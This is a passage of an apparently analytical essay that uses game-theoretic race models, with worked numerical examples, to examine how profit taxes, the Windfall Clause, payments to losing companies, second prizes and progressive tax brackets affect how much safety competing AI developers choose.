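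If losses are not fully refunded, part of the reduction in spending returns. When the winner of the three-way contest can deduct its costs but the losers get nothing, a 50 percent tax lowers each rival's spending from $20 billion to about $14 billion. This assumes that none of them has other profits. A large technology company can deduct the cost of losing the race from the income of its other businesses. If one such company competes against two start-ups, it spends about $22 billion and each start-up about $10 billion, which raises the large company's chance of winning from 33 to 52 percent. A profit tax with poor loss relief could therefore favor companies that are already rich.

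A tax without refunds for losses can also make companies more careful, if they miss out on refunds mainly after a disaster. Suppose A and B each spend $20 billion before they know who has won. Before tax, the winner is $80 billion ahead, the loser breaks even, and a disaster leaves both $20 billion down, so enmity is 0.8. A 50 percent tax with full refunds keeps it at 0.8. Without refunds, the winner keeps $40 billion and the loser still breaks even, but each company bears the whole $20 billion loss after a disaster, so enmity falls to 0.67. This advantage disappears if the loser has no income either, because then neither the loser nor a company ruined by a disaster can use its deduction.

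The European Tax Policy Forum (2017) adds that a cash-flow tax is not neutral if companies expect the rate to change. Suppose companies deduct their research costs at 20 percent today but expect to pay 50 percent on the prize. Each rival in the three-way contest then spends $12.5 billion instead of $20 billion. If they deduct at 50 percent today and expect to pay 20 percent on the prize, each spends $32 billion. A tax that companies expect a later government to cut could therefore speed up the race while the tax is in force. The Forum also cautions that managers with short horizons, who try to maximize this year's reported profit, may not weigh a deduction now against a tax bill many years away.

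Another difficulty is that investors may care about the amount they earn as well as the rate of return. The company that put in $5 billion and got back $6 billion earned the same 20 percent as before the tax, but its profit fell from $2 billion to $1 billion. With ordinary investments, it could make up the difference by investing twice as much, but it can't do that in a race with a single prize.

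The smaller amount might persuade some companies not to enter. Suppose entering the three-way contest means giving up another opportunity worth $6 billion after tax. Without a tax on the contest, each company expects $10 billion from it, so all three enter. With a fully neutral tax, each would expect only $5 billion, and one would do better to stay out. The other two would then expect about $11 billion each. Boadway and colleagues cite a similar result for entrepreneurs, that a tax distorts their decision to start a business unless what they could earn elsewhere is taxed at the same rate. The Centre for Independent Studies objects to taxes of this kind because they reduce the rewards that lead entrepreneurs to innovate. In the race model, though, having one fewer entrant reduces the danger. At an enmity of 0.8 and a capability range of 0.5, going from three teams to two lowers the risk from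 79 to 69 percent.

When investors are risk-averse, a proportional tax can have the less welcome effect of encouraging risky investment. Boadway and colleagues cite Domar and Musgrave's 1944 result that a proportional tax with full loss relief leads cautious savers to put more of their money into risky assets, because the government shares the risk. They also find that, in their own model, a cash-flow tax can lead risk-averse entrepreneurs to invest more.

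The same can happen in an AI race. Suppose a founder has $100 billion of other wealth, which would survive a disaster, and values every doubling of wealth equally. The second $50 billion of a prize is worth less to this founder than the first, so the gap between winning and losing matters less than it would to someone who valued every dollar equally, and enmity is 0.74 instead of 0.80. A 50 percent tax makes all the payoffs smaller compared with the founder's other wealth. This brings the founder closer to valuing every dollar equally, and enmity rises to 0.77. The change is small, but it is in the dangerous direction, and it occurs even if the founder has no interest in fame or power.

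### Less spending and more safety

Several of these departures from neutrality reduce what companies spend on the race, but in the race model lower spending does not by itself improve safety. Money that a company has already spent is gone whether it wins, loses or causes a disaster. If the tax treats that spending the same way in all three cases, the cost cancels out of both parts of the enmity ratio. A tax without deductions can therefore halve spending in a Tullock contest without changing the safety level.

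Lower spending could even make the race less safe. Part of the difference between companies' capabilities probably comes from how much they spend. If smaller budgets cut the capability range for A and B from 1 to 0.5, the risk would rise from 37.5 to 69 percent. Nobody knows whether budgets affect the range this way.

The effect of a tax that made labs poorer would also depend on what they cut, which the tax would not determine. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. In the baseline, a lab puts half into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, and takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If it halves the share for capability research, the same progress takes about 22 months,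 which leaves more time for safety work. If it drops its dedicated safety research instead, it still takes 18 months but accumulates safety knowledge at half the rate, so a year of safety work lowers the later hazard by about 40 percent instead of 64 percent.

The paper's illustrative figures suggest that slowing capability research would reduce the risk of catastrophe far more than spending more on safety. Three racing labs face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Requiring all of them to put a quarter of their computing power into safety lowers it to about 54 percent, while a common limit on capability research that extends the 18 months to 69 lowers it to about 4 percent. Delay helps in this calculation because safety knowledge builds up in the meantime, and because training a more capable system is itself dangerous. If the only danger came from systems in use, and it were constant whatever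 their capability, slowing down would increase the risk by prolonging exposure.

A tax without deductions has a further drawback when safety costs money as well as time. Suppose a company that expects to win can spend $10 billion on tests that make a successful outcome 12 percentage points more likely. With a prize of $100 billion, the tests are worth $12 billion to the company, so it buys them. After a 50 percent tax on the prize alone, they are worth $6 billion and still cost $10 billion, so the company doesn't buy them. If it can deduct the tests and get the loss relief, they cost it $5 billion after tax, and it buys them. A government could allow deductions for safety work but not for capability research, although companies would then have an incentive to describe as much of their research as possible as safety work.

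## How the use of the revenue changes the race

The calculations so far have left out how the tax revenue is spent, which the companies may care about. Suppose it pays for medical research that the owners of both companies value. The research then works like the shared benefit from safe AI in the earlier examples, so the tax can change the race even when it otherwise would not.

### The Windfall Clause

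The best-known proposal for spending AI profits this way is voluntary. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggest in *The Windfall Clause* that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any extremely large profits to the general good, for instance to people who lose their jobs to AI. They use annual profits of 1 percent of the world's economic output as a rough threshold, and they found no company in history that had reached it. The share owed would rise with profits.

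Signing early is cheap for a company. In one example, a company has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward, and would then owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10 percent a year, the promise costs about $650 million today, some 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. In return, the company might win goodwill, recruit researchers more easily and face less hostile regulation. The promise becomes more expensive as the windfall becomes more likely, and would cost about $13 billion at a 20 percent chance.

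O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to spread the gains from AI. Bova and colleagues argue that a pledge could also make the race safer, and they add it to the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

### How much companies mind giving the money away

In the extended model, the winner gives away a share *t* of the prize. A second number, donation enmity (*d*), measures how the companies feel about where the money goes. When *d* is 0, they value a donated dollar as much as a dollar kept. When it is 0.4, they value a donated dollar at 60 cents, and when it is 1, giving the money away is as bad to them as losing it in a disaster.

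In the earlier example of Companies A and B, with a capability range of 1, a pledge of half the prize and a donation enmity of 0.4, the winner keeps $50 billion and values its $50 billion donation at $30 billion, for a total of $80 billion. The loser also values the donation at $30 billion, and the model halves its own payoff from $20 billion to $10 billion, for a total of $40 billion. Enmity falls from 0.8 to 40/80, or 0.5, which is just low enough for full safety. Each company now expects the equivalent of $60 billion from the race, instead of $37.5 billion, although it would rather have kept the money.

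The general formula follows the same steps. If a safe win was worth 1 before the pledge, the winner now keeps 1 − *t* and values its donation at *t*(1 − *d*), which adds up to 1 − *td*. The loser gets (1 − *t*)(1 − *e*) + *t*(1 − *d*). The donation is worth the same to both, so it cancels out of the gap between them, which is *e*(1 − *t*). It does not cancel out of the difference between winning and a disaster, because nobody donates anything after a disaster. Dividing the first by the second gives

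effective enmity = *e*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *td*).

With an enmity of 0.5 and a pledge of half the prize, effective enmity is 0.25 if *d* is 0 and 0.31 if *d* is 0.4. If *d* is 1, the company puts no value on public spending, so a proportional tax is neutral and effective enmity stays at 0.5.

Nobody has measured donation enmity. It is probably high for an investor who wants a return and lower for a founder who already plans to give a fortune away.

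The formula scales down the loser's payoff along with the winner's, as a proportional tax would. If B kept its whole $20 billion after losing, enmity in the example would fall further, to 0.375.

### Who controls the money

The model also assumes that the winner and loser feel the same way about the donation, which may not be true. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the winner's management would in practice decide where the money goes. If half the profits were donated, a founder who owns 10 percent of the company would give up a claim on 5 percent of the profits and gain control over 50 percent. That is a good trade for somebody with strong political interests. The losing founder would have to watch a rival spend that money on causes the loser might detest.

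In the extreme case, the winner values the causes it funds as much as keeping the money, while the loser thinks they are worthless. If enmity starts at 0.5, a pledge of half the prize leaves the winner's payoff at 1 but cuts the loser's from 0.5 to 0.25. This raises enmity to 0.75 and makes the race more dangerous.

The essay's remedy is for all the companies to name the same beneficiaries in advance, such as everyone in the world in equal cash payments. O'Keefe and colleagues would pay the money to a separate body, but they also suggest giving companies some influence over its spending to persuade them to sign. Sharing that influence among all the companies would lower donation enmity, whereas giving it only to the winner would make it part of the prize.

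### When companies would sign

Bova and colleagues calculate who would gain from signing, mostly in a version of the race where every company learns all the capabilities before it chooses its safety level. Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by Δ and has safety level *s*. To overtake, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff would then equal that safety level. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, before the runner-up would want to overtake, so halving enmity doubles this safety level unless the maximum is reached first.

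The table shows results for two companies with an enmity of 0.5 and a capability range of 2. Without a pledge, the average risk of disaster is 23 percent. If winning safely is worth $100 billion, each company expects $57.8 billion from the race. The expected values in the table include what a company thinks the donation is worth.

| Donation enmity | Effective enmity, half pledged | Risk of disaster, half pledged | Expected value, half pledged | Expected value, all pledged |
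|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 12% | $77.0 billion | $100 billion |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 15% | $57.5 billion | $60 billion |
| 1 | 0.50 | 23% | $28.9 billion | $0 |

If the companies pledge everything, they have nothing left to compete for, so the leader chooses full safety. Each company gets the value it places on the donation, whoever wins. That value exceeds $57.8 billion as long as donation enmity is no higher than about 0.4.

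At a donation enmity of 0.4, a pledge of half leaves the companies slightly worse off than no pledge, while a pledge of everything leaves them better off. Effective enmity falls faster as the pledged share grows, so the last dollars pledged add the most safety. A partial pledge, made as a cautious first step, could therefore be the version that companies have the least reason to accept.

A full pledge benefits a company only if its donation enmity is below a limit, which equals 1 minus the company's expected payoff without the pledge, where a safe win is worth 1. The limit therefore rises as the race gets worse. With five companies instead of two, it rises from 0.42 to 0.67. This exceeds their enmity toward each other, so they would agree to fund causes they like less than a rival's victory. Halving the capability range to 1 raises the limit for two companies to 0.56. Bova and colleagues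 warn against making a race more dangerous in order to get companies to sign, since the negotiations might fail.

A company might still hold back for fear of being the only one to sign. One proposed solution is an agreement that takes effect only if every competitor joins. This protects companies from being bound alone, but it also gives each of them a veto. All companies have the same donation enmity in the model, but in a real race it could vary, and a single company above the limit could stop the agreement.

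Companies could also wait to make a pledge until they know who is ahead. Suppose the leader's advantage is 0.25, which gives it a safety level of 0.5 without a pledge, and donation enmity is 0.4. The smallest pledge that brings the leader to full safety is 62.5 percent. It raises the leader's expected payoff from $50 billion to $75 billion, while a full pledge would raise it only to $60 billion. Bova and colleagues show that a leader can gain from some pledge whenever donation enmity is below 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is its safety level without one. A donation enmity of 0.5 or less always meets this condition unless the leader is already fully safe.

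They conclude that a company that signed early would have little reason to back out once it knew its position. Their model supports this less strongly than they suggest. A leader prefers no pledge to a full one if its safety level without the pledge would be above 1 − *d*. At a donation enmity of 0.4, that means a lead of more than 0.3, which happens in 72 percent of races between two companies with a capability range of 2. In most of those races, the leader is so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway, and backing out would harm only the beneficiaries. But in 16 percent of all races, the leader would want to back out and would then take some risk, so an early pledge has to be binding.

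### What changes when the levy is compulsory

A government can tax companies without their consent, so the limit on donation enmity no longer determines whether the levy exists. The formula for effective enmity still applies, however, so the companies' opinion of the spending still affects safety.

To make the race safer, the government should spend the tax revenue on things that the people who run AI companies care about. But O'Keefe and colleagues want the public to have a say in the spending, and the public may well have other priorities, such as support for displaced workers. Medical research or disaster preparedness might satisfy both groups.

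The companies' location also matters. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that national taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. If an American company beats a Chinese one, the American tax revenue might benefit the American company's owners but not the Chinese company's. This is a milder form of the problem that arises when a founder picks the causes, and it could cancel part of the tax's benefit in the races that governments most fear losing.

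A tax has clearer advantages over a voluntary pledge in enforcement. In a 2020 critique, published later as *jan leike on the windfall clause*, the AI researcher Jan Leike argued that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape its pledge for a single year. That figure makes sense only if the company had pledged nearly all its profits, but smaller pledges create the same incentive. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that compliance might be better with a tax, although Leike notes that big internet companies already avoid most of their taxes.

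A voluntary pledge could put the more public-spirited companies at a disadvantage, because investors might prefer a company that has not signed and can offer them more of the profits. A tax avoids this problem at home because it binds every company in the country, though not competitors abroad. A tax also avoids a legal problem with voluntary agreements. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, find a tension between competition law and cooperation among AI developers, including schemes to redistribute windfall profits.

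The pledge's advantages are that it needs only the companies' agreement and could send money across borders. O'Keefe and colleagues did not think a tax with global distribution was politically feasible. The threat of compulsion can also lead companies to make voluntary offers. O'Keefe and colleagues describe how Union Minière, which made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo while the atomic bomb was being developed, became worried about criticism and nationalization. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a check for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

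### Paying the losers

A government could also give the money to the companies that lose. This narrows the gap faster than any other use of the revenue, because each dollar that moves from winner to loser reduces the gap by two dollars. If $25 billion moves from A to B after A wins, A has $75 billion and B has $45 billion. Enmity falls from 0.8 to 30/75, or 0.4, and with a capability range of 1 the risk of disaster falls from 37.5 percent to zero.

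A transfer of $20 billion would be enough. If the government instead took money only from the winner, it would need $30 billion if it spent the money on something both companies valued as highly as their own profits, and $60 billion if it spent the money on something neither company valued.

The payment has to depend on a safe outcome. Suppose the government guaranteed every AI company an income of $45 billion, even after a disaster that the economy survived. The winner would still have $75 billion and the loser $45 billion, but a disaster would also leave each of them with $45 billion. Enmity would be 30/30, or 1, and the risk would rise to 50 percent. A general promise to rescue AI companies would therefore increase the risk, unlike a share in a rival's success, which reduces it.

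Payments to losers could also attract companies that enter the race only to collect them. If the $25 billion draws in a third company that also earns $20 billion when it loses, each loser gets an extra $12.5 billion. Enmity is then about 0.57, and with three teams the risk is 41 percent, which is higher than in the original race with two companies and no transfer. A government could limit the payments to companies that were already competing when it announced them, although this would protect the incumbents.

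Sharing the prize also helps in a race to move first. In the earlier example from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where the follower gets a fifth of the AI's value, a player is willing to go first once that value reaches $100 billion. If the follower's share is 40 percent, the threshold rises to $300 billion. With an equal split, the pressure to go first disappears, and each player can decide whether to deploy on the merits alone. The paper names the Windfall Clause as a way to share the prize. But under the clause that O'Keefe and colleagues drafted, the money would go to the public, so it would reassure a rival only to the extent that the rival values what the money is spent on.

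### A second prize

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, recommend both a tax on the winner and a second prize. Their model is an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research whether it wins or not. If a company spends *x* and its rival spends *y*, the company's chance of building the dominant AI is

*ax* / (*b* + *x* + *y*),

where *a* is the best chance that its technology allows and *b* is the difficulty of the research. Each company tries to make this chance as large as possible without expecting to lose money.

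Suppose the prize is $100 billion and *b* is $10 billion. The stronger company could reach at most a 50 percent chance of success and the weaker one 40 percent. The stronger company spends $40 billion, which gives it a 40 percent chance of winning and an expected profit of zero. The weaker one stays out because it would lose money if total spending exceeded $30 billion. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that only the strongest teams will compete, but this depends on the stronger company's goal. If it maximizes profit instead, it spends only $8 billion, and the weaker company spends $22 billion.

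A tax makes the strong company spend less. If the government takes half of the prize and allows no deductions, the company spends $15 billion and its chance of success falls from 40 to 30 percent. At 80 percent, no company enters. Someone who expects the winning AI to be unsafe would see a lower chance of building it as an improvement. But the companies in this contest do not choose a safety level, so the model cannot show whether a tax would make them more careful.

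The second prize would go to a team that builds an AI less powerful than the dominant one. In the World Economic Forum's *How governments can halt the rise of unfriendly, unstoppable super-AI*, Naudé suggests that governments could provide this prize by offering to buy such a system. He expects this to make competition less intense, because the race would no longer be winner-takes-all.

In the contest itself, a second prize raises spending. If the government offers $40 billion for the lesser AI, and the strong company is as likely to end up with that as with the dominant one, the company spends $60 billion instead of $40 billion. Its chance of building the dominant AI rises from 40 to about 43 percent. Naudé and Dimitri's formula for this chance gives 60 percent, because it treats the value of the second prize as a chance of winning the first. They are still right that the second prize raises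 the chance, and they accept that this makes public control of the technology more urgent.

This seems to conflict with the transfer from A to B, where a better payoff for the loser removed the risk. The race model assumes that somebody will build the AI and is about how safely they do it. The contest is about how likely anyone is to build it, and money from outside the race makes that more likely. The conflict largely disappears if a tax on the first prize pays for the second. In the example, a 40 percent tax on the first prize would cover the cost of the second on average. The strong company would then spend $40 billion, as it did at the start, and its chance of success would return to 40 percent. A government that wants to narrow the gap without speeding up the research should therefore fund the second prize by taxing the first.

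Naudé and Dimitri also propose a tax whose rate depends on how friendly the winner's AI is, from zero for the friendliest to 100 percent for the least friendly. They don't connect this to a choice of safety level, but it could remove the incentive to cut safety in the race between A and B. Suppose the winner's tax rate is 1 minus its safety level. Before tax, a company still makes a net gain of about $0.3 billion by giving up the first percentage point of safety. But it now owes 1 percent of the $100 billion prize if it wins, which happens half the time, so the tax costs it $0.5 billion on average. Since the cut would lose money, both companies stay at full safety and the government collects no revenue. To set the rate, however, officials would have to judge how likely a powerful AI was to cause a disaster that had not happened.

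## What a progressive tax does to the gap

A proportional tax leaves enmity unchanged when the companies have only profits at stake. A progressive tax takes a larger fraction from the winner than from the loser, so it can lower enmity. How much it lowers enmity depends mainly on where its brackets fall relative to the profits at stake. The race models do not include a progressive tax, so the tax calculations below extend them. These calculations assume that the companies place no value on what the government buys with the revenue.

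### Where the brackets fall

Suppose a progressive tax exempts the first $20 billion of profit and takes 50 percent of the rest. In the race between Companies A and B, the winner earns $100 billion and keeps $60 billion, while the loser earns $20 billion and keeps all of it. Enmity falls from 0.80 to 40/60, or 0.67. With a capability range of 1, the risk of disaster falls from 37.5 to 25 percent. A proportional tax of 40 percent would take the same amount from the winner, but it would also take $8 billion from the loser, so enmity would stay at 0.80 (48/60).

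Suppose AI is worth a hundred times as much, so that the winner earns $10 trillion and the loser $2 trillion. Under the same brackets, the winner keeps $5.01 trillion and the loser $1.01 trillion, and enmity is 0.798. The government collects almost $5 trillion from the winner, but the race is about as dangerous as it would be without a tax.

The exemption explains the difference. For any company that earns at least $20 billion, this schedule amounts to a 50 percent proportional tax with a $10 billion refund. A company gets the refund whether it wins or loses, but not after a disaster, which gives it a reason to be careful. That incentive is substantial for a company that might earn $100 billion but negligible for one that might earn $10 trillion.

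The table shows what happens in the original race if the rate stays at 50 percent and the threshold moves. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Threshold | Winner keeps | Loser keeps | Enmity | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 0.80 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 55 | 15 | 0.73 | 31% |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | 0.67 | 25% |
| 50 | 75 | 20 | 0.73 | 32% |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 0.80 | 37.5% |

The best threshold equals the loser's profit. Raising the threshold up to that point gives both companies the same amount back, so the gap between them stays the same but each has more to lose in a disaster. Raising it further benefits only the winner, which widens the gap. To do much good, the threshold should lie between the two companies' profits, preferably near the loser's. With a threshold of $20 billion, the government would need a tax rate of 75 percent to bring both companies to full safety.

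A progressive tax can also lower enmity where a proportional tax would raise it. If the winner alone gets fame and power worth $100 billion, a proportional tax of 40 percent raises enmity from 0.90 to 0.925. The tax with the $20 billion exemption takes the same amount from the winner but lowers enmity to 0.875.

Two kinds of company would hardly respond to a progressive tax. One is a start-up that would earn $100 billion by winning and nothing by losing, which gives it an enmity of 1. After the tax it would keep $60 billion by winning and nothing by losing, so its enmity would still be 1. A progressive tax lowers enmity by letting the loser keep a larger share of its profit than the winner does, but this start-up would have no profit if it lost.

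The other is a large company with an older business that earns $60 billion whatever happens in the race. Its total profit is $160 billion if it wins, $80 billion if it loses and $60 billion after a disaster. All three are above $20 billion, so exempting the first $20 billion of its total profit leaves its enmity at 0.80. The best threshold for this company would be $80 billion, unless the law taxed its AI profits separately.

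### Brackets that people have proposed

O'Keefe and colleagues suggested brackets for the Windfall Clause much like those of an income tax. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. It would owe 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent on those between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything higher. In 2018 Apple's profits were about 0.06 percent of world output, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco had passed the first threshold.

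If world output were $100 trillion, the thresholds would be $100 billion, $1 trillion and $10 trillion. A tax with these brackets would raise nothing from A or B. The next table applies the brackets to larger races in which the loser still earns a fifth as much as the winner.

| Winner's profit, share of world output | Loser's profit, share of world output | Winner's average tax rate | Enmity | Risk of disaster |
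|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.799 | 37.4% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 10% | 0.778 | 35.8% |
| 5% | 1% | 16% | 0.764 | 34.5% |
| 10% | 2% | 18% | 0.781 | 36.0% |
| 50% | 10% | 44% | 0.709 | 29.5% |

Even if the winner earned 5 percent of the world's output, the tax would reduce the risk by only three percentage points. The risk then rises as profits grow, because the loser starts to pay the 20 percent rate too. Only the last row shows a larger reduction, and O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to imagine any company's profits reaching even 10 percent of world output.

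The pledge's brackets are deliberately gentle, so that a company that signed could stay competitive with those that had not, and would always be better off earning more. Those are sensible aims for a voluntary promise, but gentle brackets preserve much of the reward for winning. Bova and colleagues model the pledge with a single share, so their results do not depend on brackets.

The clause is also meant for a world in which one company pulls far ahead, which is where enmity is hardest to reduce with a tax. If the winner earns 2 percent of world output and the loser 0.1 percent, enmity is 0.95. To lower it to 0.5, a government would have to take 90 percent of the winner's profit.

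The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* mainly criticizes the clause for taking effect only after AI has made wealth extremely concentrated. The problem for safety is that companies may be racing for profits well below its thresholds.

Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes higher tax rates for the largest companies worldwide. In its example, OpenAI might pay 30 percent or more on a profit of $100 billion, while a small business pays 20 percent. If A paid 30 percent after winning and B paid 20 percent after losing, A would keep $70 billion and B would keep $16 billion. Enmity would be 0.77 and the risk about 35 percent. The proposal is mainly meant to protect government revenue as income shifts from workers to the owners of AI, and it might do that well even if the difference in rates is too small to matter much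 in a race.

Senator Sanders's bill would take half of each large AI company's stock and has no profit brackets. It would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, according to *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026). A and B would probably both pass that threshold long before either won, so each would give up half its stock and enmity would stay at 0.80. If a company later issued more shares, it would have to hand over half of those too (Axios, *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, 2026). The bill would leave a company's other businesses alone, which would help if a disaster threatened them.

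A stock levy could be progressive if the government received shares only from companies that became very profitable. O'Keefe and colleagues mention bonds that convert into stock once profits pass a threshold. If the government got half of the winner's stock and none of the loser's, A would keep $50 billion and B $20 billion, and enmity would fall to 0.60. But with a threshold of $50 billion, a company that earned $51 billion would keep about half as much as one that earned $49 billion, so it would have a strong reason to keep its reported profits below the threshold.

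A House bill from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and a colleague has a tax rate that rises with unemployment rather than profit (Fortune, 2026). The increase would apply to major AI companies generally, not just the race's winner.

To make a large difference, a schedule would have to be much steeper than most of these. With an 80 percent tax on profit above $10 billion, A would keep $28 billion and B $12 billion, and the risk would fall from 37.5 to 12.5 percent. Raising the threshold to $20 billion would reduce the risk to zero, even though both companies would pay less tax.

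### Profit growth and the decision to stop

The race between A and B has a single prize, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* earn a stream of profit. Both firms' technologies advance at the same fixed speed until the firms stop for good. The hazard stays the same or rises as the technology improves. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profit.

If its rival stood still, a firm would gain by continuing only while the percentage growth rate of its profit exceeded the hazard. When the firms are level, the point where the two rates are equal is a ceiling on how far they go, provided each can see immediately when the other stops. A firm at the ceiling can safely stop, because its rival will then want to stop too. There is also a floor, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced.

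A proportional tax moves neither the ceiling nor the floor, because it leaves the percentage growth of profit unchanged.

A progressive tax can slow the growth. Let π be profit before tax, and suppose the tax leaves the firm with

after-tax profit = *k* × π^(1 − *p*),

where *k* is a constant and *p* measures how progressive the tax is. When *p* is 0, the tax is proportional. The exponent multiplies the growth rate by 1 − *p*, so the firm's after-tax profit grows at 1 − *p* times the rate before tax. The hazard then overtakes profit growth sooner, and the ceiling and floor both come down. At a *p* of 0.3, doubling its profit before tax raises what a firm keeps by only about 62 percent.

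A numerical example in *Racing to Ruin* illustrates the size of the effect. When the firms are level, continuing raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from better technology and 0.5 from taking market share. The hazard starts at 0.2 and rises exponentially at a rate of 0.4. If time is in years, the firms reach the ceiling after about 3.5 years. A tax with a *p* of 0.3 lowers the growth rate of profit to 0.56, moves the ceiling to about 2.6 years, and moves the floor from about 1.9 to 1.4 years. If the firms continue to the ceiling in both cases, the tax reduces the chance of a disaster on the way from 78 to 59 percent. The firms may stop anywhere between the floor and the ceiling, so the tax makes an earlier stop likely but doesn't guarantee it.

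This kind of tax keeps working however large profits become, but its rates become very high. If a company with $20 billion in profit pays nothing, the average rate when *p* is 0.3 is 38 percent on $100 billion, 69 percent on $1 trillion and 84.5 percent on $10 trillion. In the race between A and B, the tax lowers enmity from 0.80 to 0.68, and would do the same if both profits were a hundred times larger.

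An ordinary tax bracket slows the growth of after-tax profit only temporarily. With a 50 percent tax on profit above $20 billion, the after-tax profit of a firm just past the threshold grows at half the rate of its pre-tax profit. At $100 billion, it grows at 83 percent of the pre-tax rate, and at $10 trillion, at almost 100 percent. A firm at the threshold that expects rapid growth to continue might therefore decide to keep going through the period of slower after-tax growth. Fudenberg and Koh's stopping rule does not cover that case, because they assume that once the hazard exceeds profit growth, it stays higher.

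Larger profits can even make firms stop sooner. In another of their examples, better technology lowers each firm's costs, and both sell to the same customers. When customers are willing to pay more, the firms already earn large margins, so a cut in costs raises profit by a smaller percentage. If the highest price any customer would pay is 5 in the model's units, the firms continue for up to 0.59 units of time. If it is 9 or more, they stop immediately. Making AI companies poorer may therefore not be enough to slow a race.

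### Racing or pacing

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can pause and resume, and each chooses a speed between 0 and 1. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. Existing systems remain risky until safety catches up, so a pause does not end the danger immediately, whereas in the earlier paper it does.

If a firm's capability is *A*ᵢ and its rival's is *A*ⱼ, the firm earns profit at the rate

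exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ).

Here α is how fast the firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast that profit falls with its rival's capability. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Racing means going at full speed, and pacing means advancing only as fast as safety does. Which of them the firms can sustain depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs:

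- lower cutoff: (1 − *g*)(α − β)
- upper cutoff: (1 − *g*)α

The lower cutoff comes from comparing a shared race with shared restraint. Suppose the two firms are level with each other and with safety. If they pace, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) and there is no risk. If they race, their profits grow faster, by (1 − *g*)(α − β), but they face the hazard. When the hazard is smaller than this extra growth, each firm prefers a shared race to shared restraint. Lasting restraint is then impossible, however much the firms trust each other, because a firm can always get at least the payoff from a shared race by going at full speed. The worst its rival can do is race too.

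The upper cutoff concerns a firm whose rival will race no matter what. If the firm is in the lead and slows to the safe speed, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. The rival's progress hurts the firm as much as before, so β doesn't appear. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, slowing is worthwhile for a while, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

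If the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the comparison uses the hazard itself. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A proportional tax leaves them unchanged. A progressive tax with *p* = 0.3 multiplies α and β by 0.7, which lowers the cutoffs to 0.35 and 0.7.

| Hazard | No tax or proportional tax | Progressive tax, *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Racing only | Racing only |
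| 0.4 | Racing only | Racing or pacing |
| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | Racing or pacing |
| 0.8 | Racing or pacing | Pacing only |
| 1.1 | Pacing only | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.8, the tax removes the racing equilibrium, so the firms no longer need to trust each other to reach the better outcome. At 0.4, it makes restraint possible, but the firms might still race.

Faster safety progress would also lower the cutoffs. In this example, the tax lowers them as much as raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.65 would. Unlike the tax, faster safety progress also lets firms pace at a higher speed and earn more while doing so.

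When the hazard rises as capability moves further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable. A progressive tax lowers the effective hazard slightly, because slower profit growth makes the distant and most dangerous part of the race matter less to the firms. In one of their examples, with the same α, β and *g*, the effective hazard is 0.90. A *p* of 0.3 lowers it to about 0.85, which is still above the new upper cutoff of 0.7, so the tax again rules out permanent racing.

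The hazards in these examples are very high. A constant hazard of 0.8 means a 55 percent chance of disaster per unit of time. At a hazard of 0.1, *p* would have to reach 0.8 before the firms could sustain pacing. A progressive tax therefore helps least where firms consider the danger small. It also may not stop a leader that is already far ahead of safety, because that leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. All of these results assume that each firm sees its rival's capability without delay.

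The published proposals are less progressive than the tax in these examples. Between $20 billion and $100 billion of profit, the 50 percent bracket above $20 billion is equivalent to a *p* of about 0.32, and the rates in Windfall Trust's example are equivalent to about 0.08. A *p* of 0.08 would lower the cutoffs only to about 0.46 and 0.92, so at a hazard of 0.8 the firms could still end up racing.

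### Unknown profits, split companies and repeal

A government would have to set the brackets before anyone knew how much a powerful AI could earn. The best threshold for A and B is the loser's profit, but a forecast of that profit could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the threshold is $20 billion and the companies turn out to earn $1,000 billion and $200 billion, enmity falls only to 0.78. If they earn $10 billion and $2 billion, neither pays anything.

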